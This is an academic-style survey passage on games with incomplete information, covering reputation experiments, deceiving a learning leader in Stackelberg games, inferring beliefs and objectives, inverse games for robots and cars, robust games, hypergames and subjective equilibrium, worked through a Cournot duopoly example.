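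After many repetitions, subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts, except that ordinary borrowers repaid more often and until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming lenders believed there was a further 0.17 probability that a borrower would prefer to repay. They called this belief a "homemade" prior because subjects brought it with them. Experimenters can set the payoffs but can't stop subjects from suspecting that others want something besides money.

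A homemade prior gives the theory some freedom to fit the data, so the theory needs testing under other conditions. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's when they used the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, and they concluded that homemade priors couldn't account for this. Their data also implied a different homemade prior from Camerer and Weigelt's.

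In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had subjects play the chain-store game with eight entrants. Ordinary incumbents often fought early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no tough incumbents. The results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) compared games with four and eight entrants, in which a third of incumbents were tough. Ordinary incumbents fought early entrants about equally often in both games, although in theory they should give way much more often when there are only four. They fought less often than in equilibrium at the start and more often near the end. Entrants did respond to reputation, and were significantly more likely to come in against an incumbent they had seen back down.

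People may build reputations without reasoning as the equilibrium requires. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) models lenders and entrants who simply learn from experience, and opponents who either exploit this learning or always act honestly or aggressively. This model fitted about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions slightly better than an equilibrium model that allowed for mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that people imitate types they don't belong to and that this influences others, but much weaker evidence for the exact cutoffs.

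### Misleading a leader who learns

The chain-store incumbent wants entrants to stay out. A player may also want to influence what its counterparty commits to. Suppose firm 1 in the Cournot duopoly can commit to an output before firm 2 chooses. Firm 1's unit cost is 3. Firm 2's is either 0 or 3, and firm 1 doesn't know which.

Firm 1 can try to learn firm 2's cost, c, by choosing a trial output, q1, and watching the response. If firm 2 responds honestly, by maximising its profit, it produces (12 − c − q1)/2, so firm 1 can calculate c from a single response. Firm 1 then does best to commit to an output of 3 + c/2.

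If firm 2's cost is 3, it can respond as if its cost were 0:

| Firm 2's behaviour when its cost is 3 | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds honestly | 4.5 | 2.25 | 10.13 | 5.06 |
| Always acts as if its cost were 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Stops pretending once firm 1 has committed | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

In the second row, firm 2 has to keep acting on the false objective, perhaps because firm 1 would otherwise notice and change its output. Firm 2 produces more than is best for it given firm 1's output, but it still gains because firm 1 produces less. The aggressive manager in the last section had a similar effect on firm 1's rival, but only if the rival could see his instructions. Here firm 1 infers the false objective from firm 2's behaviour.

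Jiarui Gan and colleagues analysed this kind of deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019). In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits first and a follower responds. Gan and colleagues pointed out that methods for learning a follower's payoffs usually assume the follower responds honestly, and showed that a leader can reduce its losses by choosing in advance how it will react to each type of behaviour.

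Suppose the two costs in the duopoly are equally likely. Firm 1 would average 7.31 if firm 2 always responded honestly. If the high-cost type always imitates the low-cost one, firm 1 earns only 4.5. If firm 1 instead commits to 3.75 whatever it sees, firm 2 has no reason to pretend, and firm 1 averages 7.03.

Firm 1 can do better still by adjusting its output less in response to firm 2's behaviour. It could announce that it will produce 3 if firm 2 acts like a low-cost firm and 3.8 if it acts like a high-cost one. A high-cost firm 2 would then be honest, because it would earn 6.76 by being honest and 6.75 by pretending, and firm 1 would average 7.19. This rule works only if firm 2 has to keep up any pretence. If a high-cost firm 2 could stop pretending once firm 1 had committed to producing 3, it would earn 9 by deceiving firm 1, and firm 1 would average 6.75, which is less than it would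 earn by ignoring firm 2's behaviour.

To choose the best false objective, the follower needs to know the leader's objective and how the leader learns. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), Georgios Birmpas and colleagues showed that a follower can compute optimal or near-optimal false payoffs, even when the follower isn't limited to a short list of types.

### Objectives that an observer can't tell apart

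A player might want to hide its objective simply for privacy. A person's online purchases, for example, may reveal their income or health. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Indistinguishability of Winning Objectives as User Privacy* (Nakanishi, Takata and Seki, 2023) defines what it means to hide an objective successfully. The players move around a network of points forever, and the path determines whether each one wins or loses. An outside observer may see the path, the network, who won, or some combination of these.

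A strategy is called *indistinguishable* for a set of objectives if the observer can't rule out any objective in the set. Suppose a player's objective is to keep returning to point A, and it wants the observer to think the objective might be to keep returning to point B. If the player visits only A and the observer learns that it won, the observer can rule out B. If the player alternates between the two points, it wins under either objective, and the observer can't tell which one it has.

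In an *objective-indistinguishability equilibrium*, no player can enlarge the set of objectives it might appear to have by changing only its own strategy. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that if each player's success depends only on which points the path visits infinitely often, an algorithm can determine whether a game has such an equilibrium, or an indistinguishable strategy for a given set.

Under this definition, an objective is hidden as long as the observer considers it possible, however unlikely. In the chain-store game, a fight with three markets left rules out neither type of incumbent, but it raises the probability of the tough type from 0.1 to 0.25. The coin-tossing row player in Renault's first game meets a stricter standard, because its actions don't change its opponent's probabilities.

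## Inferring another player's objective and belief from actions

Even a player who conceals nothing can be hard to interpret. Suppose someone refuses a bet that pays 2 in state one and costs 1 in state two. If she values money equally in both states, she must believe state one has a probability below 1/3. But she might instead think the two states are equally likely and value money more than twice as much in state two as in state one.

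Offering a player more bets won't show whether her choices reflect her beliefs or how much she values money in each state. Suppose Ann gives state one a probability of 1/4 and values money equally in both states, while Beth gives it a probability of 1/2 and values money three times as much in state two as in state one. To evaluate a bet, Ann multiplies its payment in state one by 0.25 and its payment in state two by 0.75. Beth multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.5. Beth's numbers are both twice Ann's, so they accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

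Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the problem in general. Let μ(s) be a player's probability for state s, and u_s her utility function in that state. Now take any other belief μ′ that gives every state a positive probability, and pair it with the utilities

u′_s = (μ(s)/μ′(s)) · u_s

Probability times utility is then the same as before in every state, so the new pair predicts the same choices, and an observer can infer only the product from those choices.

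The difference between Ann and Beth shows up when their beliefs change. If both learn that state one has a probability of 0.4, Ann values the original bet at 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and accepts it, while Beth values it at 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 and still refuses. A counterparty can predict their choices among bets with either explanation, but needs to know which is right to predict how they will react to news.

Tsakas's main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If she values it three times as much in that case, her indifference implies a chance of only 75%. Leonard Savage, who helped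 found the theory of subjective probability, discussed a similar example with Aumann. He admitted the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### Separating belief from utility

The usual solution is to assume that the player values money equally in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that ordinary choices can show whether some utility function with this property fits the player's choices, but not whether that function is the player's own. For example, Ann's utility function fits all of Beth's choices even though it is not Beth's own.

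According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), identifying beliefs and the relative value of money in each state are dual problems. A counterparty that knows a player's objective can therefore infer her belief from her choices, and one that knows her belief can infer how she values money in each state. A counterparty that knows neither needs further evidence to learn both.

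Economists have proposed several kinds of data for separating a player's beliefs from her objective. One is what the player says she would choose if the states had certain stated probabilities. A second is the choices of players who can influence which state occurs, and a third is how choices change as new information arrives. Tsakas objects that the first relies on hypothetical choices and that the third may need a large dataset.

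His own method adds a second uncertain event, a *proxy*, which the player doesn't care about once she knows the state. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows this but doesn't know which he got. The method then works as follows:

1. Offer her bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers. Money is worth the same to her in all the cases where these bets pay, so her choices reveal her belief. If she is indifferent between 1 for the drug and 2 for the placebo, she thinks that a husband who recovers will have had the drug with probability 2/3.
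2. Do the same with bets that pay only if he doesn't recover. Suppose the answer is 1/4.
3. Let r be her overall probability that he recovers. Her probability for the drug has to average to 1/2, so (2/3)r + (1/4)(1 − r) = 1/2, which gives r = 0.6.
4. She therefore gives a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 to his getting the placebo and recovering. Dividing this by 1/2 gives 0.4, her probability that he would recover without the drug.

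The method still assumes that she doesn't care whether he took the drug, except for its effect on his recovery. This assumption would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects, but it is easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

The same problem arises in the Cournot duopoly. Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of k and believes that firm 2 has a low cost with probability p, and firm 2 knows both numbers. Firm 1 then produces 6 − 2k/3 − 2p. An observer who sees it produce 3 can't tell whether its cost is 3 and its p is 0.5, or its cost is 2.4 and its p is 0.7. If firm 2 then proves it has a low cost, p becomes 1, and firm 1 produces 2 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. The observer can now calculate firm 1's cost, and from that its earlier belief.

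*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews a similar approach for real firms. The approach needs a variable that can affect a firm's beliefs about its rival without directly affecting the firm's own payoff. If researchers also have reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of this variable, they can recover its beliefs and payoffs in general. The study that introduced this approach found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. Researchers who assumed that its beliefs were correct would have substantially underestimated the effects of competition.

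### Risk aversion that looks like a different belief

An observer can also mistake caution for pessimism. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) considers players who share a prior but don't simply minimise their expected loss. In a numerical example, two players are each of type G or H, with all four combinations equally likely. Before learning its type, each player chooses a rule to minimise the average of the worst two thirds of its possible losses.

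In one equilibrium, each player plays D if its type is G and S if its type is H. The table compares player 1 following this rule with player 1 always playing D, given that player 2 follows the equilibrium.

| Types of players 1 and 2 | Loss from the equilibrium rule | Loss from always playing D | Actual probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and G | 59 | 59 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
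| G and H | 11 | 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| H and G | 59 | 60 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| H and H | 7 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

A risk-neutral player would always play D, because that lowers its average loss from 34 to 32.5. But the worst two thirds average 47 under the equilibrium rule and about 47.4 under the alternative, so the risk-averse player prefers the equilibrium rule. Averaging the worst two thirds ignores the best case and gives extra weight to the two worst. This has the same effect as using the probabilities in the last column, so a risk-neutral player with those probabilities would make the same choice.

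For player 2, the middle two probabilities in the last column are swapped. An observer who assumed both players were risk-neutral would conclude that they had different priors, although they share one.

Liu proves that this kind of redescription is possible for a broad class of risk preferences. Liu also proves the converse, that risk-neutral players whose beliefs fit no common prior can be redescribed as risk-averse players who have one. The converse is weakened by the fact that the risk preferences it uses can be artificial. In one case in the proof, a player's risk preference just restates its original belief. Still, the converse implies that an observer who sees a single equilibrium and knows nothing about the players' attitudes to risk can't tell whether they have a common prior.

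### Inverse games

Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars often need to estimate what others want from how they move. They usually do this by solving an *inverse game*, which means finding the objectives that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) states the problem as choosing ω to maximise

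P(ζ | ω), given that the players use equilibrium strategies for ω

where ω contains the weights in all the players' cost functions and ζ is their observed path.

If both firms in the duopoly know both costs, their outputs q1 and q2 are best responses to each other, so firm 1's cost must be 12 − q2 − 2q1 and firm 2's must be 12 − q1 − 2q2. A single pair of outputs therefore reveals both costs. In other games, behaviour may not reveal the scale of an objective. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche, 2026) fixes one weight in each player's cost function because doubling all of a player's costs wouldn't change its behaviour.

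Inverse-game methods usually assume that the players know each other's objectives, even though the observer doesn't. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 3 and firm 2's is 6, but firm 1 wrongly thinks that both costs are 3 and that firm 2 agrees, so firm 1 produces 3. Firm 2 knows both costs and wrongly thinks that firm 1 does too, so firm 2 produces 1. An observer who assumes that both firms know both costs will infer from these outputs that the costs are 5 and 7. These estimates fit the data perfectly, so the observer can't tell from the data that they are wrong.

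Methods with this premise can still be useful. *Aerial GRIPPER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that catches a moving target as it tries to escape. The drone estimates how the target trades off energy, staying on its path and getting away, and updates its own plan more than 50 times a second. It models the target as playing a Nash equilibrium, which in effect assumes that the target knows the drone's objective. The drone still caught the target in a real-world test. Because it updates its plan so often, it may only need to predict the target's next movements well, and a wrong explanation can do that if it fits the target's recent movements.

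### When each player solves its own version of the game

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, 2025) drop the assumption that players know each other's objectives. They call the usual approach level-1 inference. In their level-2 model, each agent i has a list Θ_i of its own objective and its estimates of everyone else's. It finds an equilibrium of the game those objectives define, Γ(Θ_i), and plays its own part. The actual outcome combines parts of different equilibria, as it did when the firms produced 3 and 1.

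An outside observer then has to estimate every agent's list. The problem is to choose the lists Θ_1, …, Θ_N to maximise

p(y | x, u)

subject to two constraints:

- Each agent i has a plan for everyone, (x_i, u_i), that is an equilibrium of Γ(Θ_i).
- The actual path x and actions u consist of each agent's own part of its own plan.

Here y is what the observer sees, possibly with errors or gaps. The equilibria need only be local, meaning that no agent could gain by slightly changing its own actions.

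This model can describe the firms' mistake, but it brings back the identification problem, because each firm has two unknown numbers and its output provides only one equation. If firm 1 produces 3, the level-2 model implies only that its estimate of firm 2's cost is twice its own cost minus 3. Its own cost and its estimate could both be 3, which is the truth, or they could be 5 and 7, the level-1 explanation. Khan and colleagues' agents reveal more because they act repeatedly, and in the driving example below the observer already knows most of each agent's objective.

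Khan and colleagues analyse how much error a level-1 observer makes in linear-quadratic games, where the equilibrium conditions are linear equations. Let M be the matrix of these equations when everyone knows the true objectives, M_i the matrix for agent i's version of the game, and z_i the solution of agent i's version. If the observer sees every action without noise, the smallest possible level-1 error, measured as half the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual actions, is at most

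½ Σ_i ( σ_max(M_i − M) / σ_min(M) · ‖z_i‖ )²

where σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, which measure the most and the least it can stretch a vector. The bound shrinks to zero as the agents' estimates approach the truth. Small misunderstandings therefore do little harm to a level-1 observer's fit, unless σ_min(M) is close to zero, which makes the equilibrium very sensitive to the objectives.

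Khan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error and conclude from it that the error depends on how much the agents' versions of the game differ. The bound can't guarantee a positive error in every game with quadratic payoffs, since the level-1 observer of the duopoly had no error. But a level-1 observer with many actions to explain and few parameters to adjust will often fit those actions badly. In their simulations of a three-step game, level-1 inference became much less accurate as the agents' estimates diverged, while level-2 inference was less affected.

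Khan and colleagues prove that the error in level-2 inference is not a convex function of the estimates, even in linear-quadratic games. In their counterexample, two sets of estimates have errors of about 0.06 and 0.60, and the set halfway between them has an error of 0.40. If the function were convex, the error halfway could be at most the average, 0.33. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the estimates in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so it can settle on estimates that no small change would improve, even though better ones exist.

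### Two cars and one lane

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated cars that start almost side by side in different lanes. Both cars have the objective of driving in the middle of the same lane, 1 metre from the edge of a 4-metre-wide road, and they must stay at least 2 metres apart. Each car's objective also includes keeping to a certain speed without accelerating or braking hard. In 64 runs of up to 15 seconds, the cars' estimates of each other's target varied from 0.5 to 4 metres.

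When both estimates were right, the second car changed lanes safely. When they were moderately wrong, it often still succeeded, though sometimes with an aggressive manoeuvre. Larger errors often led to deadlock, in which neither car made room for the other. Errors between moderate and large sometimes led to a deadlock that the cars later resolved.

Khan and colleagues then applied both kinds of inference to one of the runs that began with a deadlock. Early on, both methods wrongly estimated that the cars were aiming for the middle of the road, at 2 metres. Level-2 inference also wrongly estimated that each car thought the other was aiming there, which would explain the deadlock. They attribute the error to non-convexity. The algorithm also started with a guess of 2 metres for every unknown, so the early observations may have contained too little information to change that guess.

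When the second car began to change lanes, the algorithm quickly found that car's true belief about the first. Its estimate of the first car's belief moved in the right direction, towards the other lane, but never reached the true value. Once the cars had separated, the first car would have driven the same way whatever it believed about the second car's objective, so its driving gave no further evidence of that belief. Watching any player with a dominant action, such as player 2 in the matching game, likewise gives no evidence of what that player believes about the other.

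The test was favourable to the method, because the simulated cars behaved exactly as the level-2 model assumes. Unlike real drivers, they also never revised their estimates of each other. Such revisions could make beliefs easier to infer. Suppose firm 2 in the duopoly produces 1. If firm 1 has a cost of 5 and expected this output, it has no reason to change its own. If its cost is 3 and it expected firm 2 to produce 3, its best response to the output it has just seen is 4. An observer who sees firm 1 raise its output from 3 to 4 in the next period can therefore infer that it had misjudged its rival.

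### Choosing actions that reveal a cost

A counterparty in the game can experiment, because its own actions affect what the other player reveals. In the version of the duopoly where firm 2 can't produce more than 1 unit, suppose firm 1 moves first. If firm 1 produces 4 units, firm 2 produces 1 whether its cost is 0 or 6, so firm 1 learns nothing about that cost however often it repeats this. If firm 1 produces 5, a high-cost firm 2 produces only 0.5. The experiment reduces firm 1's profit from 16 to 15 if firm 2's cost is low. If the cost is high, firm 1 earns 17.5 and learns that it should produce 6 from then on, earning 18 each time.

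Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study how a leader should experiment when its follower makes mistakes. The follower chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost), so cheaper actions are more likely, especially if λ is large. The leader knows λ and the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters. In each round, it estimates the parameters from past responses and then chooses its action to minimise

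expected cost − ρ × information

Both terms depend on the current estimate. The information term uses Fisher information to measure how strongly the follower's response to the leader's action would depend on the unknown parameters. The weight ρ shrinks towards zero, so the leader experiments less as it learns.

Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's estimates converge to the true parameters. If costs are quadratic, the leader's actions also converge to the ones it would choose if it knew those parameters. In 300 simulated runs of 100 rounds, a leader that experimented was closer to the best action in early rounds than one that only minimised its expected cost, but the other eventually caught up.

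It could catch up partly because the proofs assume that different parameters lead to different behaviour whatever the leader does. Under this assumption, even a leader that never experiments gets some evidence in every round, and experimenting only speeds up its learning. The example of the firm with the small factory violates this assumption, and firm 1 learns nothing there unless it produces more than 4.

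The follower in Chen and colleagues' model also doesn't try to mislead the leader. *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers a follower that may randomise its responses to hide its objective from a leader who chooses informative actions.

### Keeping several explanations open

Most methods for inverse games produce a single best estimate, which can be dangerous when evidence is limited. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot car that meets another driver at an intersection. The driver has only just arrived and may go straight or turn left across the robot's path. A method that picks the most likely explanation may conclude that the driver is going straight, when an experienced human would still be careful.

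Suppose a driver has a 0.2 chance of turning left and otherwise goes straight. Driving on costs the robot 10 if the driver turns and nothing if the driver goes straight, while waiting costs 1. A robot that is certain the driver will go straight drives on, but a robot that accounts for both possibilities waits, because its expected cost of driving on is 2.

Jain and colleagues train a neural network that contains a game solver on records of past interactions, which don't need to be labeled with the drivers' true objectives. The trained network produces samples from a probability distribution over another driver's objectives, fast enough to use on the road. It can also use camera images, which might show a turn signal before the driver's motion reveals what they want. In simulations, it led to safer decisions than methods that use a single estimate of the driver's objective, without making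 the robot less efficient.

Bianchin and colleagues use a simpler method. They keep a normal distribution over the weights in each player's cost function and update it after every observation. A normal distribution has one peak, so it suits uncertainty about how cautious a driver is better than uncertainty about whether the driver will go straight or turn left, because an average of those two goals would describe neither.

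These distributions cover what the players want, but not what they think others want. Both methods assume that the players are in equilibrium in a single game, so they would have to attribute a deadlock between two cars to the cars' goals, even if a misunderstanding caused it. The method of Khan and colleagues can represent the misunderstanding but produces only one explanation at a time, and they describe reasoning about competing explanations as an open challenge.

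## Models that do without a shared prior

Two drivers who each misjudge the other's target lane, and never consider that they might be wrong, do not share a prior. Several kinds of model allow for players like these. In the Cournot duopoly with a private cost, the price is 12 minus total output, firm 1's unit cost is 3, and firm 2's is 0 or 6. The predicted outputs depend on what firm 1 assumes about firm 2's cost:

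| Firm 1's assumption | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output if its cost is 0 | Firm 2's output if its cost is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs are equally likely, and firm 2 knows that firm 1 thinks so | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| The cost is whichever is worse for firm 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| The cost is certainly 6, and firm 2 knows that firm 1 thinks so | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The cost is certainly 6, but firm 2 thinks firm 1 knows the true cost | 4 | 5 | 1 |
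| Either cost is possible, with no shared probabilities | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 2 |

The first row is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

### Playing for the worst case

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed *robust games* in 2006. The players know which payoffs are possible but attach no probabilities to them. Each chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff, given the others' strategies, and it is common knowledge that everyone does this.

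In the duopoly, the worst case for firm 1 is a low-cost rival, because that rival produces more. Firm 1 therefore produces 2, as if it knew that its rival's cost was 0, and a low-cost firm 2 produces 5. A high-cost firm 2 also expects firm 1 to produce less, so it produces 2 instead of 1.5.

Firm 1's caution lowers its profit even in the worst case. Against a low-cost rival it earns 4, compared with 4.5 in the Bayesian equilibrium, because firm 2 produces more when it knows that firm 1 is cautious. If the two costs are equally likely, firm 1 averages 7 instead of 9, and firm 2 averages 14.5 instead of 11.25. If firm 2 didn't know that firm 1 was cautious and produced 4.5 or 1.5, depending on its cost, firm 1 could produce 2.25 and earn at least 5.06.

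*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) measures uncertainty on a scale from 0, where players know the payoffs, to 1, the maximum. If firm 2's cost can be anywhere within 3δ of 3, where δ is the level of uncertainty, firm 1 produces 3 − δ. To an observer who knows the cost is actually 3, this looks like a small mistake. At δ = 1, firm 1 produces 2, firm 2 produces 3.5, and firm 1 earns 7 when it could have earned 7.56. Radi (2017), in *Robust games*, argues that worst-case reasoning gives rational players a motive for playing near-equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

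The main objection to worst-case play is that it ignores evidence. Suppose firm 1 learns that only one rival in a hundred has a low cost. Under worst-case play, it still produces 2 and earns an average profit of 9.94, while in the Bayesian equilibrium it would produce 3.98 and earn an average of 15.84.

One reply is to let the evidence limit which probabilities a player considers. Loizou (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, studies players who know a set of possible probability distributions and prepare for the worst one. His players have no private information, but the idea carries over to the duopoly. If firm 1 thinks the probability of a low cost is between 0.4 and 0.6, it acts as if the probability were 0.6 and produces 2.8. If the evidence shows that the probability is at most 0.05, the firm produces 3.9. This approach gives the Bayesian equilibrium when the set contains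 only one distribution and becomes the robust game when it contains all of them.

This answers the objection, but Loizou still assumes that the set is common knowledge among the players. If firm 2 thought firm 1's range was 0.3 to 0.5, it would expect firm 1 to produce 3 instead of 2.8.

### Players with mistaken views

In 1977 Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames*, in which each player has its own version of the game. A player's version may leave out other players or actions, or get someone's preferences wrong. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the versions differ. In a second-level hypergame, at least one does. *Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews the theory.

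Suppose firm 2's cost is 0, but firm 1 is sure that it is 6 and that everyone knows this. Firm 1 produces 4 and expects firm 2 to produce 1.

| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 makes no mistake | 2 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| Firm 2 doesn't know about the mistake | 4 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Firm 2 knows about the mistake | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Firm 2 gains only 1 from knowing about the mistake, while firm 1 gains 4 from firm 2 knowing. Firm 2 would gain much more if it could prove its cost and so correct the mistake.

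Firm 1 can even profit from a mistake that firm 2 knows about. If firm 1 always believes that firm 2's cost is 6, it earns 4 when that cost is 0 and 16 when it is 6. With the two costs equally likely, it averages 10, compared with 9 in the Bayesian equilibrium. Its overconfidence works like an owner's public instructions to a manager to compete aggressively. If firm 2 doesn't know about the overconfidence, firm 1 averages only 8.

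A *hypergame Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. The duopoly with an unnoticed mistake has none. The only equilibrium in firm 1's version has firm 1 producing 4 units and firm 2 producing 1, while the only one in firm 2's version has them producing 2 and 5, so firm 1 produces 4 and firm 2 produces 5. If firm 2 couldn't produce more than 1 unit, outputs of 4 and 1 would be an equilibrium in both versions, and firm 1 would observe nothing that revealed its mistake.

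Hypergames are most distinctive when a player hasn't thought of an action. Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't realise that scissors is allowed. The player would choose paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, and an opponent who knew this would win with scissors. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare this to Bennett and Malcolm Dando's analysis of the fall of France in 1940. A modeller could turn the rock-paper-scissors example into a Bayesian game by making the player certain that scissors has a terrible payoff. This would predict the player's choice correctly but misdescribe the reason for it.

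If firm 1 expects a price of 7 and sees a price of 3, Bayes' rule can't correct its view, and the hypergame alone doesn't determine what the firm will think next.

A player may also be unsure how its opponent sees the game. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe a version of the theory, *hypergame normal form*, in which a player lists several views the opponent might hold, gives each a weight, and averages the strategies they lead to. If firm 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on its rival producing 1 and 0.2 on its rival producing 5, it expects the rival to produce 1.8 on average and produces 3.6 itself. The weights reintroduce probabilities, but only firm 1 needs to hold them.

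Hypergames began as a way to analyse conflicts after they had happened, so one objection is that a modeller with hindsight can explain too much. In the duopoly, for example, any output from 0 to 4.5 is firm 1's best response to some view of its rival. But a modeller can find out the players' views first, from documents or interviews, and then predict their behaviour. Once the views are fixed, the prediction in the duopoly is as exact as in any other model. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) tries to validate some of the theory's predictions with a case from the oil shipping business, but a single case is weak support.

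### Subjective equilibrium

In a *subjective equilibrium*, each player maximises its expected payoff under its own belief, and the beliefs don't have to agree. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, applies this idea to a prisoner's dilemma between players who care about each other to different degrees. Player i values each unit of the other's payoff at α_i units of its own, and only player i knows α_i. A pair of rules, f_1 and f_2, is an equilibrium if f_i(α_i) is the action a that maximises

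E_μi [ u_i(a, f_j(α_j); α_i) ]

for each player i and every α_i. Here μ_i is player i's own belief about the other's altruism, α_j.

In one of Hashidate's examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the defector gets 2. Suppose Ann and Bob both have an α of 0.5. If Bob cooperates, Ann values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 1. If Bob defects, she values cooperating at −1 and defecting at 0. She therefore cooperates if she thinks Bob is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate.

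Suppose the only other type of person is selfish and always defects. If Ann and Bob each think there is a 0.8 chance that the other is altruistic, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate. This holds even if only one person in ten is actually altruistic. But if Bob thinks the chance is only 0.5, he defects. Ann knows his rule, so she defects too, although her own belief is still 0.8.

Hashidate also considers players who doubt their own beliefs. Such a player evaluates an action by the lowest value, over all beliefs μ, of

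expected payoff under μ + θ × (distance of μ from the player's best guess)

where the distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A low θ means that the player has little confidence in its best guess and gives more weight to bad possibilities. Below some level of confidence, cooperation collapses, even if the best guess was right. Ann starts with odds of 4 to 1 that Bob is altruistic and needs odds of at least 2 to 1, so she can't afford much doubt.

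Ann knows Bob's rule but may be badly wrong about how common altruists are, which is odd because if she learned the rule by watching people like Bob, she would also have seen how often they cooperate. *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (Bergemann and Morris, 2017) cites a similar argument by Eddie Dekel and colleagues that the learning that could explain equilibrium play would also tend to produce a common prior. Subjective equilibrium therefore seems best suited to players who know how others reason but have little experience of how common each type is.

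### Selling data to a rival

Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, use subjective equilibrium to price information. At least three players each pay 1 to bet on heads or tails, and those who guess right share the pot. If nobody is right, everyone gets a refund. All players see a public record of past results. Player 1 also has a longer private record, and the others don't know that anyone has more data than they do. As in Khan and colleagues' level-2 model, each player plays an equilibrium strategy for the game as it sees it.

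Suppose there are three players, and the public record suggests that heads has a probability of 0.8. Players 2 and 3 bet on heads and expect everyone else to do the same. Player 1 has a longer record, from which she estimates the probability of heads at 0.4. She bets on tails, which gains her 2 if she is right and loses her 1 if she is wrong, so she expects to gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

If she sold her extra data to player 2, both would bet on tails and have to share any winnings. By her estimate, each would then lose 0.1 on average. Before any payment for the data, she would be 0.9 worse off and player 2, who would otherwise lose 0.4, would be only 0.3 better off, so no price suits both and there is no sale.

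If the data did change hands, player 3 would gain 0.2 on average, because it would be the only player still betting on heads. More generally, Casaburi and colleagues find that competition between well-informed players can benefit an uninformed one. They also find cases in which a player loses nothing by giving data away, and trades that fail in small markets but work in larger ones.

These prices depend on player 1's estimate of the odds and on the other players' ignorance of her data. Anyone using the model to price real data would need evidence for both.

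### Beliefs that only have to fit the evidence

The weakest kind of subjective equilibrium does not restrict beliefs. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to some private belief about what the others will do. The paper calls this equilibrium "very weak". In the duopoly, this equilibrium allows firm 1 to produce anything from 0 to 4.5.

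Mazorra strengthens it by requiring players to consider every action by the others possible. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 60 who is certain that all other bids are below 50 might bid 55 or 1,000, but one who rules nothing out bids 60. Mazorra applies the stronger version to people who share the cost of a service and can create fake identities. This version is enough to prove, without a common prior, a limit on how inefficient one well-known cost-sharing method can be.

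Another way to restrict beliefs is to require them to fit what the players observe. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's action is a best response to its belief, and the belief correctly predicts what the player observes. The belief can still be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium of a game with known payoffs, players are right about that too.

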